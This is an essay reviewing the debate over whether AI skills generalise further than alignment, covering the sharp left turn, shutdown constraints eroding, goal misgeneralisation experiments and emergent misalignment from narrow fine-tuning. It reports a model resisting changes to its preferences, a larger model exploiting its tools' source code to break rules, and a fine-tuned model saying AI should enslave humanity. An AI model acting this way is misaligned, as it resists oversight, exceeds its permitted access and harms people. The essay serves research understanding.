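Yudkowsky's prediction about 222 + 222 = 555 is an instance of the broader claim that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. Capabilities are skills such as planning and programming, and alignment is the match between what an AI tries to do and what its developers want it to do. If the claim is right, an AI that learns to cope with very unfamiliar situations will keep its skills there but stop acting on some of the values its developers meant it to have.

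People who defend the claim give two reasons, often together. The first is that some values get in the way of solving problems, so an AI that gets better at solving problems will find ways around them. The second is that the world exposes mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. These reasons lead to different predictions. If the first is right, even a constraint that training had instilled exactly as intended would erode. If only the second is right, the AI would keep whatever values it already has, which does harm only if they were wrong to begin with.

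### Constraints that get in the way

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses a fictional company called OpenMind to illustrate conflict. Its engineers use many games and simulations to train an AI to let certain characters take it out of a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for keeping its side effects small. They also train it to stop persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely. The training works, and the engineers conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. Soares expects the lesson about wishful thinking to carry over to new situations and the lesson about shutdown to fail.

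Both lessons held equally well in the games, but seeing risks accurately helps with almost any goal, while letting someone switch the AI off helps with almost none. Soares compares the shutdown training to old mistakes in arithmetic, which get "steamrolled by the development of arithmetic".

He calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn". The AI's skills start to work very well in fields far outside its training, including ones that let it reshape the world, but its alignment doesn't carry over to them. The AI need not redesign itself for this to happen, since humans outdid every other animal without being able to alter their own brains. Yudkowsky adds that a fast gain in capability would probably break many safeguards at about the same time, leaving engineers little chance to learn from one failure before the next.

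In Soares's account, the pressure on the shutdown training comes from the AI's pursuit of its goals, so its strength depends on how much the AI cares about the future. An AI that wants to run a factory for ten years loses a great deal if its operators switch it off today, while one that only wants to finish the current paragraph loses very little.

### One bypass in 300 routes

A capable AI can reach the same decision by many routes, and a constraint has to hold on every one of them. A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose that each new route has a 1% chance of bypassing the constraint, that these chances are independent, and that a single bypass is enough to defeat it. Then

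chance of surviving n routes = 0.99^n

The chance that the constraint lasts falls to a half after 69 routes and to 4.9% after 300. For that chance to be 95% after 300 routes, the risk on each route would have to be about 1 in 5,850.

Testing provides only limited assurance. Suppose that the developers try 300 routes and find no bypass. If the true risk were 1% per route, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none. By the usual statistical standard, they can therefore rule out a risk above 1% but not one slightly below it, and at that risk the next 300 routes would probably include a bypass. Even this limited assurance assumes that the new routes resemble the ones they tried.

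The result is very different if one mechanism governs all the routes. Perhaps every plan the AI makes goes through the same check on whether its operators have asked it to stop. If that check has a 1% chance of being faulty, the constraint survives 300 routes with a probability of 99%, and it survives three million with the same probability. A real system might fall somewhere in between, with some routes under the shared check and a separate 1% risk on each of the others:

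| Share of the 300 routes under one check | Chance that the constraint survives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 96% |
| All | 99% |

In every row, the average is three bypasses per system. Nearly every system has a few when the routes are independent, but with one shared check, one system in a hundred has 300 and the rest have none.

The clock-addition networks suggest why someone might expect wider capability to break learned values. In the tidiest of them, the rule worked as a shared mechanism and the network stored the exceptions separately. But a constraint could be the shared mechanism rather than a list of exceptions, for example if an AI learned to follow its operators' instructions as a general rule.

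The calculation also treats routes as random draws, but an AI trying to finish a task will look for routes that work. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. An AI trained not to lie may find a way to take control without lying. Carlsmith points out that this would be a problem even for an AI with an excellent human conscience if it had enough ways to take over, but he thinks developers can restrict those ways. By the same formula, cutting the open routes from 300 to 30 raises the constraint's chance of survival from 5% to 74% without changing the AI's values.

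### Mistakes that nothing exposes

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but that it has nothing to correct when the AI's goal matches the intended one only in training, because the AI makes no errors there. He also thinks that skills spread to new fields because good reasoning has a fairly simple core, and that good values have no such core. Soares adds that very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, just as different people sharing out apples run into the same arithmetic. What the AI uses those lessons for remains a "free parameter", which training might set to almost anything.

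An AI researcher writing in 2026 gave an example that fits the comparison to sums. Suppose a flaw in the training data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. Later, the model's simulation of a suspension bridge goes wrong in a storm. The model can trace the fault back to a logarithm and redo the calculation without assuming the answer begins with 2. Now suppose another flaw teaches the model to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. The model may notice that it wants people to depend on it, but nothing will go wrong as the simulation did. Whether it tries to change that desire depends on its other desires.

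Careless training also does less harm to skills than to values. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records and gave it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still learn a lot. A similar mistake is unlikely to teach it the values they wanted. Training can favour the wrong values even when it runs as designed. After millions of calculus problems, an AI with a conscience might stop to ask whether solving more was the best use of its time, and it would then score slightly worse than an AI that kept working.

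A network trained only on sums without carries can learn the wrong rule in much the same way. Sums with carries turn up sooner or later, though, and a wrong total causes trouble, whereas somebody has to supply the missing cases for values and specify the right choice in each.

The lack of correction is a reason to think that developers who train an AI for skill and honesty together will probably get real skill and a substitute for honesty that looked the same in training. It gives no reason to believe that honesty, once an AI really has it, works in fewer situations than arithmetic does, though "generalise further" could be read that way. The substitute may also generalise well. New capabilities matter because they create situations in which honesty and its substitute lead to different actions. For example, an AI that wants to be thanked behaves just like one that wants to help until it finds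 a way to get thanks without helping.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares draw much of their confidence from natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. It favoured humans for their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they spread copies of their genes, including through relatives. It gave them hunger and a liking for sex rather than a desire for fitness itself, and these led to much the same behaviour at the time. Later people invented contraception, and few saw any mistake to correct. Soares notes that thoughtful people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but show no interest in replacing their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

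This is an example of missing correction. It is much weaker evidence about conflict, because humans never had a desire for genetic fitness that growing intelligence could have weakened.

Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argues that human abilities took off because culture began to preserve learning that evolution had almost entirely wasted. A brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, but in most species nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Even if each human generation passed on only one ten-thousandth of what it had learned, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it. AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of small ones that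 they discard.

Pope also denies that modern human behaviour shows a trained system failing in a new environment. Each person learns afresh from the surroundings they grow up in, so ancient and modern people are more like two networks with the same design and different training data than like one network moved to a new environment. This is a good objection to treating contraception as a case of OOD failure. It is less reassuring about an AI that keeps learning after its release, because the new surroundings would become part of its training.

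Carlsmith points out another difference. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have given them a desire for it. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before developers train them to behave well. An AI can understand these concepts without caring about them, but training can at least build on them.

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he proposes a different analogy, in which a minor deity called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn, along with drives such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. She tests them in the Africa of the time, then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and playing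 video games to satisfy their drive to explore. Ev stands for the AI's developers, and her absence stands for a long period when AIs work things out without supervision.

Whether Ev has failed is debatable. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think she should be fairly pleased: humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. He replies that Ev could have had any of several aims and still produced the same design, so if people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on her aim. The story supports the conclusion that developers in Ev's position should expect surprises, some of which may be unpleasant. This is weaker than the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares draw from evolution.

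### Knowing what people want

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary, the main reason is that people can usually judge an outcome long before they can bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still have a firm opinion about whether to make one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can include preferences about things nobody can do yet, and an AI that is unsure can ask.

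This is a strong reply to missing correction, because human judgement can provide correction that the rest of the world does not, including on many things the AI cannot yet do. It is a weaker reply to conflict, because an AI may know that its operators would object to a plan and go ahead anyway. Byrnes thinks this is the central point of the dispute. Optimists assume that the AI is firmly motivated to be obedient or helpful, while pessimists ask whether that motivation would last through large changes in what the AI knows and can do.

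The changes that concern Byrnes come from learning without new training data. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They think of ideas, judge which ones are sound, and build on those. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, relied on a simulator to determine who had won. Software can check a mathematical proof, but nothing comparable exists for law or military strategy, where people must rely on their sense of whether ideas fit together. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available AI models could not yet judge ideas and build on them in this open-ended way to any significant degree. AI has since proved major theorems, but his concern extends to fields where answers are much harder to check.

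An AI that learned this way would keep discovering new things to do, which would keep putting it in unfamiliar situations. Its skills would carry over, since testing and improving ideas works in any field. Byrnes considers several reasons to hope its values would carry over too.

People might take part in each discovery and say what they want as new options appear. This is how they use language models now, and Byrnes thinks it works because people still do most of the judging and building. He expects developers to create systems that no longer need people to do that work.

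The AI might also apply its inventiveness only to the problem it is given, not to its own motives. Soares has argued that real invention requires an AI to reflect on its own thinking, and that this will lead it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes is undecided, and says the answer depends on how the AI works and how developers train it. He adds that obedience might not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses whose risks, in his view, far outweigh its benefits. An AI that persuaded them to stop would be questioning human preferences, so Millidge's argument would no longer explain where the AI got its good judgement.

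Or developers might do better than Ev, who never managed to make humans want to spread their genes. They can look inside a network and try to tie its motivation directly to a chosen concept. Byrnes says only that such plans are not certain to fail. The chosen goal would have to last through one discovery after another without anyone correcting it, and he leans towards pessimism.

### Whether a nearly corrigible AI would help

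Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that corrigibility might correct itself. An AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate. It would therefore help with repairs and build successors that were even more corrigible. Christiano calls the set of starting points from which this works a "basin of attraction". If such a basin exists, corrigibility supplies the missing correction, and developers only need to build an AI that starts inside the basin.

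*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that engineers can repair only the faults they notice. Its example is a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag. To be confident that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they also need to know how storms differ from lakes and how much stronger to make each part. AI developers have no comparable theory. Their easiest remedy for bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may remove the cause or only teach the AI to pass the test.

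On this view, a cooperative AI would not help much because it might be unaware of its own faults. A person can likewise be unaware of an ambition until it comes within reach. The essay accepts that each repair improves the odds a little, but predicts that the benefit will level off once the visible faults are gone.

The essay's conclusion, that this approach is almost certain to fail, is harder to assess. It comes from imagining many faults that could escape every test and judging how likely each one is. Like the calculation with 300 routes, this reasoning depends heavily on whether the faults are independent. If most of them would come from one flaw in how the AI understands its overseers, a long list of possible faults does not imply a high chance of failure.

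### Whether values must be exactly right

Carlsmith accepts that training may leave AIs with strange motives, and asks how much this would matter. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Even if nothing later turns schmonesty into honesty, the second AI need not be dangerous, because the two concepts might agree in every situation that matters. People differ in how they would apply "honest" to far-fetched dilemmas, and can still trust each other in unusual circumstances.

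Carlsmith thinks much depends on what the AI does with the concept. An image classifier can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even if it does so differently from a person. But if someone asked it for the most cat-like image possible, a small difference between its concept and ours could have a large effect. An AI that reshapes the future to score as highly as possible on its goal is looking for a similar extreme, while an AI that rejects disobedient or power-seeking actions is doing something closer to sorting photographs. Carlsmith says pessimists have given at least sketchy arguments that a slightly wrong long-term goal would lead to a worthless future, but he has seen no similar argument that slightly wrong corrigibility would lead an AI to seize power.

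Carlsmith also doubts that the change in circumstances has to be as drastic as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike those it was trained on, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's capability while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at the new level before giving it any. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If the AI could not tell the sampled cases from the others, the dangerous situations would no longer be outside its training distribution.

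He is more worried about conflict. Developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, and any constraint on these AIs has to be strong enough to outweigh the advantages of breaking it. But making the constraint absolute causes other problems. An AI with an absolute ban on lying might refuse to answer any question, because its answer could have a one-in-a-billion chance of counting as a lie.

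A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that even a carefully weighted constraint would last. People stick to rules partly because they like to see themselves as people who do, and the commenter saw nothing in current training that would give an AI a similar motive. The AI would then mainly care about results, and the constraint would not be part of its deeper motives. Carlsmith thinks relying on such strange minds to turn down power might work, but he calls it extremely dangerous.

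### Evidence that counts both ways

Critics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, accuse it of counting only the evidence that suits it. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about people who worry about alignment in general. He says they treat the erratic behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such episodes as evidence that it is easy.

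Probability theory supports this complaint. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and expects an alarming incident with 90% probability if alignment is hard and 60% if it is easy. An incident should raise their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 60%, and a period without one should lower it to 20%. Someone who thinks incidents are almost equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy can disregard a quiet period, but then has to disregard incidents too.

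Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do treat good and bad behaviour alike as evidence. They were pessimistic before chatbots started misbehaving, did not expect bad cases so early, and barely changed their minds when those cases appeared. An AI that only wants rewards will behave well as long as it cannot escape control, so they learn little from good behaviour now about how it will behave later.

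That position is consistent, but it fits badly with some of their public arguments. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a 2024 experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that well-informed people predicted this in the 2000s. A successful prediction deserves credit if the opposite result would have counted against them.

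In 2022 Soares wrote that he would not take good answers to moral questions from a language model as much evidence that alignment is easy. He said his mind could be changed by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by AIs that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He could not say which levels, and admitted that people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. His view can therefore be refuted in principle, but it is hard to tell when that has happened.

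*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the danger seriously but disputes Yudkowsky's confidence that disaster will follow. As the essay reconstructs it, a central step in MIRI's case is that nobody can predict what an AI will do once it has far more power and options than it had in training. That is a good reason for alarm, but it cannot by itself justify Yudkowsky's estimate that disaster is more than 98% likely.

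A reader pointed out to Byrnes how well language models understand what people mean and how gradually they have improved. Byrnes answered that the sharp left turn he describes has not happened yet, so we cannot tell from today's models how values would fare in it. That is a fair point about the sharp left turn, but conflict and missing correction are more general and should have effects that researchers can measure in much weaker systems.

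### What experiments could show

To test for conflict, researchers could train a model to follow two rules equally reliably: one that interferes with its work, such as stopping whenever an operator asks, and one that doesn't, such as signing its messages with a particular name. They would then train the model on difficult tasks, rewarding only the results and leaving both rules out of the training. Models often forget things they no longer practise, so a weaker stopping rule alone would not show conflict. If the conflict argument is right, the stopping rule will fade faster than the signature, and the gap will widen as stopping disrupts the work more. If both rules faded at the same rate, the cause would probably be ordinary forgetting.

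Researchers could test missing correction by planting a false belief and a mistaken value in the same model. The belief could be the one about logarithms, and the value could be a desire for thanks instead of a desire to help. After more training with feedback only on whether the model's work succeeded, the false belief should disappear and the mistaken value should remain. A correctly learned value should also remain, provided it did not interfere with the work. If the mistaken value instead moved towards the intended one without any feedback about it, that would support Christiano's idea of a basin. Game-playing agents that stay skilful while pursuing the wrong goal are also relevant to missing correction, but they provide little evidence about conflict, because the intended goal did not interfere with their skills.

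Researchers could also test whether a constraint depends on one mechanism or many by training, say, 100 copies of a model from different starting weights and trying each on the same 300 new routes. If the risks were independent and averaged 1%, the typical copy would fail on about three routes, and only about five copies would have no failures. If a single mechanism with the same 1% risk governed every route, about one copy would fail on all 300 and the others on none. The average failure rate over all copies and routes would be about 1% in both cases, so it would not reveal this difference.

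Pope proposes a test for developers who are about to make a model more capable. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and suggests picking one of each and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expects some interference, such as settings that need readjusting, but he doesn't expect any technique to stop working completely. If many of the advances seriously damaged the techniques, that would count against his view. If the techniques kept working, that would be weaker evidence against a sharp left turn, because the advances on the list are small compared with the change Soares predicts.

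## Game-playing agents that keep the skill and lose the goal

The first experiments to show agents keeping a skill but losing the goal in new situations date from 2021 and 2022. They used reinforcement learning to train agents, tiny by current standards, on simple video games. These experiments are much more relevant to missing correction than to conflict.

The best-known game, CoinRun, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates as many different levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorising routes.

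In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 game levels where the coin was always against the end wall, then tested them on levels where it was placed randomly. The agents still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent scored almost the same when they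 made the coin invisible.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

"Go to the end" is only a guess at what the agents had learned. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

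### Lost skills, lost goals and wrong rewards

By Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different task instead. A system counts as capable if a little tuning would get it to do the intended task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

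One of their games shows how this differs from an ordinary loss of skill. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it could follow a bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles, losing points at one sphere after another, even though its input included the rewards it had just received. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. An agent that gets stuck would usually score about 0 or 1, but the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored well below zero.

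*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more mathematical test. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some goal, or that it only reacts to its immediate surroundings. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and the first explanation fits the path better. In a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths that led to the goal's old position, and 6.7% for paths that wandered because the starting point had moved.

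The right remedy depends on whether an agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with one learned part that predicts the results of its actions and another that evaluates those results. Better predictions should reduce blunders. But if the evaluating part rates the wrong results highly, better predictions also make the planner more effective at bringing them about.

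Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a wrongly specified reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the agent's behaviour scores on the training reward in the new setting. Exploiting a bad reward still scores well, while pursuing a misgeneralised goal scores badly. The designers of CoinRun rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, so running past it earned nothing. If they had rewarded agents for reaching the end of the level, running past the coin would have earned the full reward.

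In real systems, it can be hard to tell which of the two faults has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But its raters were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur in the same system.

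### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also found an example in arithmetic, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Their prompt described a computer that asks for the values of any unknown variables and gives the answer once it has them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. In the example j + o − 6, the computer asks for j, then for o, and then gives the answer.

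Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", was told 6, and answered 8. It could add, and it generally asked for the right number of values when there were unknowns, but it always asked at least one question before answering.

All ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something before answering". The written instruction favoured the first rule, but the model followed the second, so here the examples outweighed a plain statement of the rule. Calling the second rule a goal slightly overstates it, since a habit of opening with a question would explain the behaviour equally well. The example does show that the problem can occur outside reinforcement learning, and even without training that changes the weights.

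### Whether the agent made a mistake

One could object that the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong, because every training level rewarded "go right" exactly as much as "get the coin". The researchers knew which goal they meant, but they left it out of the data. The same problem arises with plus and quus, and Langosco and colleagues largely accept the point. They write that when the data fit both goals, misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere.

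The objection is a fair defence of the agent, but it also implies that a correct reward does not determine what an agent will pursue. Developers can't avoid this problem just by being more careful than the researchers were, because any training set leaves countless features of the world unchanged. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is trained to book restaurant tables when there is no pandemic.

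CoinRun is limited as a test of the 555 argument. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns an exception that training has instilled and that later breaks, whereas the CoinRun agent probably never had the goal of getting coins. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence of this inside the network. They trained a helper program to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. A helper given the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's internal state called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to call near ledges, where many coins happened to be. The agent's internal state seems not to have represented the coin at all.

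The objection also fails when the training data did distinguish the goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and shields earn nothing but destroy monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around. In games of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Their training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

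Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much training data must distinguish the intended goal from a similar one before an agent learns the intended goal. In one of their mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a third game.

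A simple average explains why rare cases have so little influence. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner may score 0 on those levels, but it does perfectly on the rest, so

shortfall in average score ≤ α

With α at 1%, the mouse loses at most a hundredth of a point per level on average. Training that gets within a hundredth of a point of the best possible average could therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on inductive bias. Shutdown requests would presumably be rare in most training too, and a system that mishandled them would lose just as little.

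### Looking for the cases that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to stop training for the average. For each level they calculate the agent's regret:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

The corner-seeking mouse may have an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret is 1 on a level where the cheese is elsewhere. A second program searches for levels with high regret and adds more of them to training. In theory, an agent whose regret is at most ε on every level will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of those levels, however different from the original mix.

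In practice the method helped a good deal. In the corner maze, every version of it worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version, which edits levels and uses the best possible score on each, worked in all three games even when only one original level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But trainers usually don't know the best possible score. When the same method had to estimate it from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Every version also depends on someone being able to create situations that distinguish the goals before release, and to reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy in a maze with cheese, but much harder when the situation is a real opportunity for an AI to escape its operators' control.

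An agent could also notice that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tried several versions of this in CoinRun, and all of them did better than getting no help. An agent that asked when it was uncertain about its next move mostly did so at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. An agent that doesn't represent the coin has no reason to become uncertain as it passes one.

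Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. The agent formed two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training, and a person chose between them by picking one of two pictures. That one choice provided information about the goal that 100,000 training levels had not. After further practice in the new setting, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent had no such practice, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method, which belongs to the company where Armstrong works.

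People can also read an agent's rule directly if the agent is simple enough, though nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent in the form of a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The agent had learned to cross a room that contained lava and always had the same layout. The tree showed that the agent only followed the wall and avoided the lava. Training on random layouts fixed this.

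### Predicting which goal an agent will take away

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict misgeneralised goals from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

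The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about such pairs.

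Shape generally counted for more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A general rule about which features networks learn to rely on would have to explain both results.

More important for learned values, the agents kept their preferences from the first round through the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. The old object never appeared in the second round, so nothing in that round corrected the old preferences. This is roughly what the missing-correction argument predicts, though the system was very small.

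An old preference could also block a new one. In Brown and Young's model, training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, and the features the network learns fastest take most of the increase. Suppose the level is 6 and the network learns shape twice as fast as colour. Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 2. If the next goal is a black cross, its shape already has a value of 4, so training adds only 2 more. "Black" gets a third of that, or about 0.7, whereas it would have reached 2 if the agent had started with the black cross.

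A version of the model fitted only to agents trained for one round also predicted the choices of agents trained for two. But the order of the rounds seems to matter less than this example suggests, since a version that ignored it did almost as well.

### Whether more capable agents do it more

In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research on how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale. They also noted that they had designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples don't show how common it is. A direct test would be to train agents of increasing ability in the same ambiguous way and compare the goals they learn. Nobody seems to have run this test yet, and the closest evidence is mixed.

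*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that misgeneralisation should shrink as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations. It notes that many of the examples depend on very simple agents, and that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from a mouse in a maze, but it is less convincing as an argument about goals, because a system that can describe what its designers wanted may still do something else. The agent that followed the wrong bot, for example, kept following it even though it could observe its score falling the whole time.

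Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether frontier models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran models on the same tasks repeatedly and separated errors that recurred from errors that varied between runs. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variation. The effect of model size differed between experiments. A misgeneralised goal should produce recurring errors, so this is some evidence against the idea that such goals will cause most failures in long-running agents. But recurring errors could still do most of the harm even if they are a smaller share of the total.

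*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests conflict more closely by giving agents performance targets that they can meet by breaking rules. In one family of models, the larger model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe. The larger model had read the source code of its tools and exploited what it found, while the smaller one used the tools as provided. In another family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and worse in only 1.2%. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how safely a model behaves.

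Evidence of goal misgeneralisation in general-purpose AI is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a single weak positive result and suggests that the behaviour may have been random or inconsistent rather than directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of two explanations could tell those possibilities apart in a small grid, but they warn that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

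## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads further than intended

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer in the training set had a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and none came with a warning. Nature Asia, summarising the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. These answers included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

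In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe two control sets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither set made the model broadly misaligned. The answers in the teaching set were the same as in the harmful one, so the code alone can't explain the spread. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving someone insecure code without a warning implies bad intentions, unlike giving it to a teacher who asked for it.

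Yudkowsky expected a general skill to wear away a trained exception, but in this experiment the exception spread to behaviour that nobody had trained.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

Insecure code is only one of many ways to produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, science and mathematics. GPT-4o itself wrote 6,000 questions for each subject and three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

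The OpenAI researchers then looked for what had changed inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they tested the 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful training by artificially strengthening each one. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment. The most influential was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

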